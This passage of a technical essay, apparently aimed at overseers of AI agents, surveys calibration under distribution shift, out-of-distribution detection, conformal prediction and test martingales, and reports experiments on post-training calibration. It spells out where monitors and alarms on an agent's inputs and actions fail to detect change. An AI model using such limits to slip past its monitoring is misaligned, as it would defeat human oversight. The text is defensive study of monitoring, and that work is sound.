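One remedy is to recalibrate after the shift, using unlabelled inputs from the product. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the calibration loss in use equals the loss on the training data weighted by the density ratio. In the example, the weights would lower the single confidence from 91.5% to 67%. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) has the same aim, and notes that some earlier methods needed labels from the new setting. *Transferable Calibration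 with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) applies the weights to the expected calibration error and adds steps to reduce the estimate's bias and variance. It also reports that existing methods for adapting a classifier to new data raised its accuracy but worsened its calibration. These corrections all depend on good weights, so they don't help with type C, and each new use of the model needs a new correction.

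The alternative is to prepare for many mixes in advance. *Multicalibration*, which comes from research on algorithmic fairness, requires predictions to be unbiased on many overlapping groups at once. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, use a version with a list $\mathcal{C}$ of weighting functions. Let $y$ be 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $f(x)$ be its confidence. The condition is that, for every function $c$ in the list,

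$$\bigl|E_p[c(x)\,(y-f(x))]\bigr|\le\alpha.$$

This is useful because a density ratio is a weighting function. If $c$ is the ratio $w$ for some future mix, the expression inside the bars equals $E_q[y]-E_q[f(x)]$, the gap between accuracy and average confidence in that mix. For the model that always reports 91.5%, the gap in the product is 67% − 91.5%, or −24.5 points. For the model that reports 95% and 60%, the gap is zero for every mix of A and B. If the true ratio is not in the list, the size of the gap is at most $\alpha$ plus the average distance between the true ratio and the closest function in the list.

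A predictor of this kind does not need to be retrained for each new population. Kim and colleagues call this property *universal adaptability* and prove that such a predictor does nearly as well on a new population as importance weighting designed for that population. The training algorithm searches for a function on which the current errors do not cancel out, corrects the predictions, and repeats until it finds no more such functions.

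They tested this by predicting 15-year death rates in one US health survey from another that had sampled older people and minorities more heavily. The rate was 17.6% in the survey they were predicting and 27.7% in the one they predicted from. Importance weighting was off by 2.4 percentage points, an ordinary machine-learning predictor by 1.1 and the multicalibrated predictor by 0.5. But weighting did better among people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%. It was off by almost nothing for that group, while the multicalibrated predictor was off by 1.8 points.

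Kim and colleagues also exaggerated the difference between two samples of polling data on who had voted. Under extreme shifts, importance weighting was right on average but highly variable. One multicalibrated predictor kept its errors low, but another, which used decision trees as its weighting functions, made considerable errors when the shift had a different mathematical form. So the list of weighting functions has to contain something close to the shift that occurs.

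The condition above is the weaker form of multicalibration, which concerns only averages. Suppose a model is 40% confident on half of the type-B questions but gets 80% of them right, and is 80% confident on the other half but gets only 40% right. Its average confidence on B equals its accuracy, but anyone using its confidence to decide which answers to trust would trust the less accurate half. The stronger form also requires confidence to match accuracy at each level of confidence. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration itself can carry over to a new mix of inputs, and *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates for unseen populations. These results still require that the relationship between inputs and right answers stay the same, and that the original data cover the inputs that matter.

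### What cannot be learned without new answers

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked how far a cleverer algorithm could get. Their learner has labelled cases from training and unlabelled inputs from use, but no labelled cases from use. They considered three assumptions:

- covariate shift holds;
- the inputs in training and in use are similar, in the sense that the rules the learner can choose from barely distinguish them;
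- at least one of those rules does well on both.

Covariate shift together with only one of the other assumptions does not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the theorems, which show that for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is some assignment of correct answers under which the learner has at least a one-half probability of being wrong on at least half the inputs it meets in use.

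Type C shows why similarity matters. Even if one rule handles A, B and C perfectly, another rule fits the data on A and B equally well and gives the opposite answer on every C. This is the same ambiguity as the one between "safe" and "saferous", but here it is a theorem about every possible learning algorithm.

The survey also gives an example in which similarity holds but no single rule works in both training and use. Inputs are points along a line. Those at odd positions occur in training and all have the answer "no", while those at even positions occur in use and all have the answer "yes". The learner may only choose one dividing point, with "yes" to its left and "no" to its right. Such rules can hardly separate the two sets, so similarity holds. Each set has a perfect rule, but any rule that does well on one does badly on the other. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no point occurs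 in both sets.

Even ordinary training works if the inputs in training and use are similar and one rule does well on both. An overseer can use unlabelled inputs to check whether the inputs are similar, but checking whether such a rule exists generally takes some labelled cases from use.

Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the trouble can arise even without inputs like C, which have no weight. In one of its theorems, no input is more than twice as common in use as in training, and every input in use has the same answer, so the learner needs only to find out whether that answer is "yes" or "no". One labelled case from use would settle it. Without one, the number of cases required grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For a trillion possible inputs, an error rate of 10% and a 10% chance of failure, the learner needs at least 775,000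 cases. The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem, because the learner gains information only when an input turns up in both the labelled sample from training and the unlabelled sample from use.

The number of possible prompts is vastly more than a trillion. If we instead assume that similar inputs have similar answers, the minimum amount of data the learner needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, and language models represent text in thousands of dimensions. These are worst cases, and real data are often easier to learn from. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which unlabelled inputs collected during use make up most of the data the learner needs.

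### Can unfamiliarity itself be learned?

An overseer might ask only that a model reliably flag unfamiliar inputs, even if it can't answer them correctly. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Their learner trains only on labelled familiar cases, then must label new familiar inputs correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. They call the problem learnable if the learner's loss approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

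If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible, the problem is not learnable for any class of rules that disagree about what to flag, because the two distributions can overlap. When the same input can come from either, whether to flag it depends on how common it is in each, and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar one.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. This happens if the class of rules has a finite *VC dimension* (a measure of how many different labellings the rules can produce), each input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary learning possible, so detection is harder in this sense. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number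 of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length are finite in number, but this helps little in practice. One way to succeed with a finite number of inputs is to flag everything absent from the training data, which works only once those data include nearly every familiar input.

The positive results depend on restricting which distributions can occur. If the number of possible familiar distributions is limited, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the best performance on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style can meet this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere, and that different situations need different detectors.

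*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can be guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that detection works reasonably well in practice, and shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. An overseer who does not know which case applies, however, would not know how much data is enough.

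Experiments on image classifiers illustrate the need for assumptions. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far the classifier's internal representations of them lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because classifying the training images had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. In larger classifiers, keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that worked best for one set worsened detection of others. Knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore helped a great deal, but an overseer usually lacks this knowledge.

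### Why low likelihood is a poor test

Flagging prompts to which a language model assigns low probability may fail to catch unfamiliar ones, since the same method failed in tests on images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a model called Glow, trained to estimate the probability density of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow assigned much higher density to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it had trained on.

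Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. The familiar photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of model showed the same effect, as did models trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect partly by the average and variance of the pixel values in each dataset.

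An outcome can be more likely than any other single outcome and still be strange. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But someone who saw 100 heads would have reason to suspect a different coin, because sequences with about 10 tails are so numerous that they account for most of the probability. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's likelihood is *typical* of the model, rather than merely high. This check worked on many of the difficult image pairs, but results for the same pair varied drastically from one model to another.

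Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the failures to errors in the models' probability estimates, so a more accurate model might do better. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues that even the true density is the wrong quantity, because it need not be lower on unfamiliar data. The better test is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is under two distributions. In the running example, type B makes up only 10% of the calibration data, so it is less likely than A there but still familiar. The ratio of 8, rather than B's low probability, indicates that a B question probably comes from the product. Similarly, a language model may assign a lower probability to a harmless question full of rare names than to a dangerous request in ordinary words.

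A ratio requires a second distribution, so someone must again say what the unfamiliar inputs might look like.

### Guarantees that allow a refusal

The impossibility results for adaptation concern a learner that must answer every question. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain. The learner receives labelled training cases and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary with full knowledge of the system may have chosen, and then decides which test inputs to answer. For any class of rules with bounded VC dimension that contains the right rule, the paper guarantees a low rate of wrong answers on the test inputs and a low rate of abstention on inputs from the training distribution.

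The method has the learner look for rules that agree on the training data but disagree on the test inputs, and abstain where they disagree. Rules that fit A and B equally well can disagree about C, so the learner would abstain on C. The guarantee does not limit how often the learner abstains in use, so if every question in the product were of type C, the learner could abstain on all of them and still meet the guarantee.

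The guarantee is not currently achievable for a large language model. The VC dimension of a network with billions of parameters is so large that the bound would require an impractical amount of data. The algorithm also needs a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any given set of cases, which nobody can do exactly for large networks. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), by Kalai and Kanade, relaxes the second requirement. Their algorithm needs only a "reliable" learner, one that almost never makes one of the two kinds of error, such as a false alarm. The proof still concerns classes of rules far simpler than a language model. A developer could imitate the idea by training several models and flagging inputs on which they disagree, but this would not carry the guarantee, because the models might all make the same mistake.

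A different approach is to test the whole batch of inputs. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give the learner labelled cases from training and unlabelled inputs from use. The learner either certifies that its classifier will have a low error rate in use or rejects the batch. It must not reject when the inputs have not changed, so it cannot satisfy the definition by rejecting every time. It may still reject a batch after a harmless change.

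Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms for simple rules, such as a flat boundary between two classes, when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as the bell curve. An overseer cannot yet run this kind of test on a language model, because the model is not a simple rule and prompts do not follow such a distribution. Importance weighting is much easier to compute and can also adjust the answer sets of conformal prediction, but it does not protect against inputs missing from the calibration data.

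### When the right answer changes

All the methods so far assume covariate shift, and that assumption fails in cases like the shop that shortened its refund period. Suppose the mix is again 90% A and 10% B, type A consists of questions about refunds, and the new policy changes the right answer to 30% of them. The model keeps giving the old answers, so its error rate on A rises from 5% to about 32%, and its overall error rate from 8.5% to about 33%. That is as bad as the earlier shift from A to B, but every density ratio is now 1, so the weighted estimate is still 8.5%.

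An alarm that monitors only the customers' questions receives the same information whether or not the policy has changed, so it goes off equally often in both cases, and its recall equals its false positive rate. More unlabelled data cannot help. Adding the model's answers and confidence doesn't help either, since the model produces them from the same questions.

Ben David and colleagues prove that reweighting can even do harm in such a case. In an example based on the survey's, training inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is "yes" below 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" again above 0.9. The learner can choose only one threshold, with "yes" below it and "no" above. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, which gets 10% of them wrong. In use, every input is above 0.9, so the unweighted rule always answers "no". Reweighting moves the threshold to 1,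 which changes every answer to "yes". If the right answer there is still "yes", reweighting turns a rule that is always wrong into one that is always right. If the right answer has become "no", it does the reverse. The labelled training data and the unlabelled inputs from use are identical in the two cases, so the learner cannot tell from them whether to reweight.

An overseer could detect a large change by checking a few answers from the product. Among 50 answers, the overseer would expect about 4 errors at the old error rate and about 16 at the new one. Detecting a change that affected one question in a thousand would require checking far more answers.

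Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on what the model can see. Suppose an agent may send customer records to an outside auditor until a manager withdraws permission. If the withdrawal is recorded only in a system that the agent and its monitor never read, the request looks the same before and after, so no score computed from it can distinguish the two cases. If the prompt includes the current permissions, the withdrawal changes the input but not how the right action depends on it. A prompt with permission withdrawn is then either covered by the calibration data or a type-C input that a detector has some chance of flagging.

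## Theory: what conformal prediction guarantees, with and without a shift

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores on past cases to build sets of answers that omit the right one no more often than a chosen rate. It can also produce alarms with a limited false-alarm rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Its guarantees hold for any model, however poor, as long as new cases resemble past ones. When they do not, several later versions restore part of the guarantees, but each requires another assumption.

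### The 90th of 99 scores

Suppose an overseer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers, none of them used to train the model, and wants sets that miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. The procedure, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's predictions badly, such as one minus the probability the model gives that answer.
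2. Compute the score of the right answer to each of the 99 questions.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ questions and an error rate of $\alpha$, it is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives A 60%, B 25%, C 10% and D 5%, the set is A and B.

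The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 old scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability that it contains the right answer, called its *coverage*, is 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

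This argument holds even for a poor model, though its prediction sets will be large. With fewer than nine calibration questions, position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ lies beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every answer.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how much coverage varies between calibration sets when cases are independent. The standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1 point with 999.

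An overseer who trusts only sets with a single answer should also expect less than 90% accuracy. Suppose half the questions get sets with every option, which always include the right answer, and the other half get a single answer that is right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but one in five of the answers the overseer acts on is wrong.

### From answer sets to alarms

The same ranking argument gives an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. The calibration cases are now inputs known to be familiar, and nobody needs their right answers. The score measures how unusual an input looks, for example by its distance from the training data in the model's internal representation. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the *conformal p-value*:

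$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as unusual as the new one}}{n+1}.$$

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, the probability that $p\le t$ is at most $t$. An overseer who has 99 calibration inputs and flags every new input with $p\le 0.05$ will flag an input when at most four of the 99 look at least as unusual. On average, the overseer will flag at most 5% of inputs from the calibration distribution.

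This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch unfamiliar inputs. If the score is unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar, the alarm goes off for about 5% of unfamiliar inputs, just as it does for familiar ones. It can also go off less often for unfamiliar inputs. The image model Glow gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on, so an alarm based on low likelihood would go off less often for house numbers than for familiar photographs.

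"Familiar" here also means coming from the calibration mix. Suppose, as in the running example, that 10% of calibration inputs are type B and have the highest scores. An alarm at 5% then flags half of type B. If type B grows to 80% of the traffic, the alarm flags 40% of all inputs, even though the calibration data contained every kind of input the overseer sees.

Keeping false alarms rare takes a lot of calibration data. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the overseer can tolerate about one false alarm a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration cases is $1/(n+1)$, so the alarm can't go off at all with fewer than 9,999 cases. With exactly 9,999, it goes off only when an action looks more unusual than every one of them. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is also an average over calibration sets, and there is about a 5% chance that the overseer's own set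 of 9,999 gives false alarms at more than three times that rate.

Bates and colleagues also show that alarms that share a calibration set are not independent, because one unlucky set distorts them all. This matters when an overseer combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains anything unfamiliar. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine them, assumes independence. For large samples with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

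The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence. It limits the average share of flags that are useless, which is closer to what a busy reviewer cares about. To flag ten of 10,000 inputs and keep that share below 10%, each of the ten must have a p-value of at most 1 in 10,000, so the overseer again needs 9,999 calibration cases.

### Coverage on average and case by case

Even when the calibration data matches the data seen in use, coverage can fail completely on a rare kind of input. Suppose 1% of inputs are unusual, both in calibration and in use, and the prediction sets never contain the right answer for them. Average coverage is still 90% if the sets cover 90.9% of the other inputs, so an overseer who checked only the average would notice nothing wrong. If unusual inputs later became half of all inputs, coverage would fall to about 45%.

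*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall even if they are wrong for every patient under 25. Statisticians call the overall rate *marginal coverage*. Each patient would want *conditional coverage*, a guarantee that the ranges are right at that rate for patients with the same characteristics.

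Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. Their theorem applies when no single input value has a positive probability, as with exact measurements. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every such input would have to produce ranges of infinite average length.

For any input $x$ and any answer $y$, however absurd, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a second world that is almost identical to the real one, except that $x$ occurs with some tiny probability and its right answer is always $y$. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method would behave the same way. In the second world, its set for $x$ must contain $y$ at least 90% of the time, so the same must be true in the real one. Since this holds for every $y$, the method is no more informative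 than one that ignores the data and returns every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Unlike an exact measurement, a particular prompt has a nonzero probability, but the difference is small for rare prompts. If a prompt has a probability of one in a million and there are 1,000 calibration cases, the same argument shows that each possible answer must be in the prompt's prediction set at least 89.9% of the time.

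A natural compromise is to require coverage in every sufficiently large group instead of at every input. Barber and colleagues prove that this hardly helps if the groups can be arbitrary. Demanding 99.9% coverage overall guarantees 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of inputs, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. The theorem shows that no method can do substantially better than this crude approach, which gives very large sets.

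Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for groups that someone defines in advance. The overseer computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases, so each group has its own 90% guarantee. If a group has no calibration cases, its prediction sets contain every answer, which is a useful warning. But if nobody had defined a group for scenes with vases, the coffee robot would assign such a scene to an existing group and use that group's threshold.

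### Weighting past cases

When the mix of inputs changes but the right answers do not, density ratios can correct the threshold in the same way as they correct an error rate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case $x_i$ a share of the total weight:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

where $w$ is the density ratio and $x$ is the new input. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration cases up to that score add up to $1-\alpha$. The rest of the weight belongs to the new input, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite.

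In the running example, type A has a weight of 0.22 and type B a weight of 8. Suppose the target is 95% coverage. The table shows how often sets might miss the right answer with and without weights:

| Threshold | Missed on A | Missed on B | Missed in the calibration mix | Missed in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 2% | 32% | 5% | 26% |
| Weighted | 1% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

The product has more hard questions, so the weighted threshold is higher and the prediction sets are larger. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that a shift towards easier inputs has the opposite effect.

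Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They shifted the mix of inputs artificially and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. The weighted version covered 90.8% with the true density ratios and 91.0% with ratios estimated from unlabelled inputs. Its coverage varied more between repetitions than ordinary conformal prediction's had without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. Density ratios are much harder to estimate for text than for five numbers.

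The method also requires that every kind of input in use can occur in the calibration data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly. The rarer an input is in calibration relative to use, the larger its own share of the weight. If type B made up only 1% of 1,000 calibration cases, each new B question would have a weight of 80 and a share of 80/1,080, or 7.4%. That exceeds the permitted 5%, so the set would include every answer. An input of type C, which is absent from calibration, would have an infinite weight, so its set should also include every answer.

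In practice, that warning is easy to lose. One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used to estimate the ratios sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which made the input's weight infinite and caused numerical problems. They therefore capped the probability at 99%. The cap is harmless when the probability of 1 is an artefact of the classifier. But for a truly new kind of input, the cap replaces an infinite weight with a finite one, and the method may then return a small set with no valid guarantee.

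Weighted coverage is also an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives guarantees for a single set, including some that apply when the density ratios are estimated. In one of its examples, the ratio is 21 in a small region and about 1 everywhere else. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though the weights of most cases have barely changed.

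### Limiting the loss when the shift is unknown

An overseer who can't estimate density ratios may still be able to bound the loss of coverage from a shift. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, coverage falls by at most this distance, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes.

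If 1% of the traffic is of a new kind and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.01, so coverage falls from 90% to no less than 89%. The sets may still miss the correct answer on every input of the new kind. The shift from 90% to 20% type A has a distance of 0.7, so the bound guarantees only 25% coverage, while the unweighted sets above achieve 74%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extend this idea to data that change over time. They give each past case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and prove that

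$$\text{lost coverage}\le\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. For independent cases, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. The overseer should therefore give most weight to the cases most like the new one, usually the recent ones.

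Suppose each case counts 1% less than the one after it. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per case, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points. Right after a sudden and complete change, the bound gives no protection. It allows a loss of 37 points once 100 new labelled cases have arrived, and 5 points after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on Australian electricity data that drifted over two and a half years. Against a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of cases and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. Their weights don't weaken the guarantee when there is no shift, but the method of Tibshirani and colleagues can lose coverage even on exchangeable data if the density ratios are badly estimated.

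The bound also holds when the right answers change, because the distances are measured over inputs and answers together. They therefore can't be measured from inputs alone. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating the distance impractical without the densities, and proposes other ways to estimate the loss from unlabelled data. The bound can be far too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the bound permits a loss of more than 100%, while a bound based on a smaller measure of distance still allows a guarantee of 90%.

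Barber and colleagues write that if a new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Correcting the error rate as labels arrive

An overseer who learns the right answers soon after the model gives its own can adjust the sets continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after each case:

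$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and their step size $\gamma=0.005$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points. The two balance when one set in ten misses.

After $T$ cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

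$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

whatever the data. If the working rate starts at 10%, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof needs no assumption about the shift, because once the working rate falls below zero the sets contain every answer and cannot miss. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the size of the sets fluctuate more.

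*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that when a shift may be large, sudden and unknown, the other extensions of conformal prediction it covers no longer apply, while this online version still does but with a weaker guarantee. If a sudden shift made every set miss, there could be 23 misses in a row before the sets grew to include everything. That may be tolerable when forecasting stock-market volatility, one of the problems on which Gibbs and Candès tested the method, but an agent can do irreversible harm with one mistake.

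A long-run average can also hide a persistent failure. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar and the prediction sets always miss on those inputs, the algorithm settles at 90.9% coverage on the others. That meets its overall target of 90%, so it doesn't need to correct for the misses later.

### Guarding against every shift up to a chosen size

Another approach needs no data from use at all. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, choose a maximum size of shift and raise the threshold enough to maintain coverage under every shift up to that size. They measure size by a family of distances called *f-divergences*. For one of these, the size $\rho$ is half the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the calibration distribution, where $w$ is the density ratio. If a threshold has coverage $\beta$ without a shift, its worst possible coverage under a shift of size $\rho$ is

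$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

or zero if this is negative. To guarantee 90% coverage for $\rho=0.01$, the overseer needs a threshold with about 93.5% coverage on the original distribution.

Large shifts require a much more conservative threshold and more calibration data. The change from mostly A to mostly B has a size of about 2.7. To guarantee 95% coverage under every shift of that size, the threshold needs 99.95% coverage on the original distribution, which takes more than 2,200 calibration cases. With weights, a threshold with 98.5% coverage was enough in the table above, because the overseer knew which inputs had become more common. Without that knowledge, the threshold must also protect against shifts that never happen.

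In return, the guarantee does not require the shift to be a covariate shift. It depends only on how the scores of correct answers are distributed, so it can cover changes in the correct answers and even new kinds of input, provided the distribution of scores shifts by no more than $\rho$. But $\rho$ is hard to choose. Cauchois and colleagues offer ways to estimate plausible shifts from variation within the existing data, but describe them as heuristic. Variation among past inputs need not indicate how far a new product or policy will depart from them.

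Small shifts are hard to avoid even when people try. Cauchois and colleagues cite work in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image collections. The published models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on one new set and by more than 11% on the other.

### Betting against a stream of inputs

Sometimes no single input looks strange enough to flag, but the traffic as a whole has changed. A *test martingale* detects this by tracking the fortune of an imaginary gambler, who starts with \$1 and bets on each new input's p-value before seeing it. If the inputs are exchangeable, every bet is fair, so the fortune does not grow on average. An alarm set to go off when the fortune reaches \$100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the betting continues.

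This works only if the p-values are independent, and p-values computed from the same fixed calibration set are not. The usual solution is to compare each input with all the inputs before it and break ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, after a long run of familiar inputs, one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and each unfamiliar input is unusual enough to have a p-value of at most 0.01. P-values that low then occur about 2% of the time instead of 1%. A suitable bet doubles the fortune whenever $p\le 0.01$ and multiplies it by $0.98/0.99$ otherwise. The bet is fair without a shift, because $0.01\times 2+0.99\times 0.98/0.99=1$. After the shift, the fortune grows by about 0.4% per input, so it typically takes about 1,200 inputs to turn \$1 into \$100.

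About 12 of those inputs are unfamiliar. The alarm does not identify which ones, and the model will already have acted on all of them. The alarm also depends on the bet. Betting only on p-values below 0.1 would lose money on the same stream. If the change is slow, the new inputs gradually become part of the history and look less unusual.

Barber and colleagues mention that researchers have used such sequential tests to detect changepoints, and that an earlier conformal analysis found drift in the electricity data. A test martingale can use scores of right answers as well as inputs, so with labels it could detect a change in the right answers, such as one caused by the shop's new refund policy.

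### Choosing a version

An overseer with unlabelled traffic could use density-ratio weights if the right answer to a given input is unlikely to have changed. The overseer should send inputs with very large weights to a person instead of capping the weights. The overseer could also use a conformal p-value to flag individual inputs, and a test martingale to detect when the calibration data need replacing.

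If labels arrive promptly, the online method of Gibbs and Candès is the natural choice, because it needs no assumption about the shift. But if each label arrived 500 cases late, a shift that made every prediction set miss the true label could cause more than 500 misses before the sets fully adjusted. For slow drift, the overseer could give recent labelled cases more weight, but in the example with a drift of 0.0001 per case, the same delay would raise the possible loss of coverage from 2 percentage points to 12.

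When the overseer has neither traffic nor labels, as before a product's launch, only the robust threshold of Cauchois and colleagues applies. They would have to guess the size of the shift, and could not check whether the guess was large enough until labels from the product arrived.

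## Experiments: confidence before and after post-training

Early evidence that post-training can damage calibration came from GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two graphs of the model's confidence on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each graph, the researchers grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and counted how many in each group were right. Before post-training, confidence and accuracy nearly matched, with an ECE of 0.007. Afterwards the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large. Both versions did equally well on multiple-choice exams on average, so post-training had changed the model's confidence without making it less knowledgeable. (The graphs include the options that the model did not choose. Most later studies count only the chosen answer, so their errors are not directly comparable with these.)

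Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had seen a similar change the year before, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The base models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters, and larger models were better calibrated. A model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, a developer could have chosen it on one and used it on the others. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

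The base models became less accurate and less well calibrated when the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it examples did not help. It was much better at comparing the listed answers than at judging whether any of them was right.

### Which stage does the damage?

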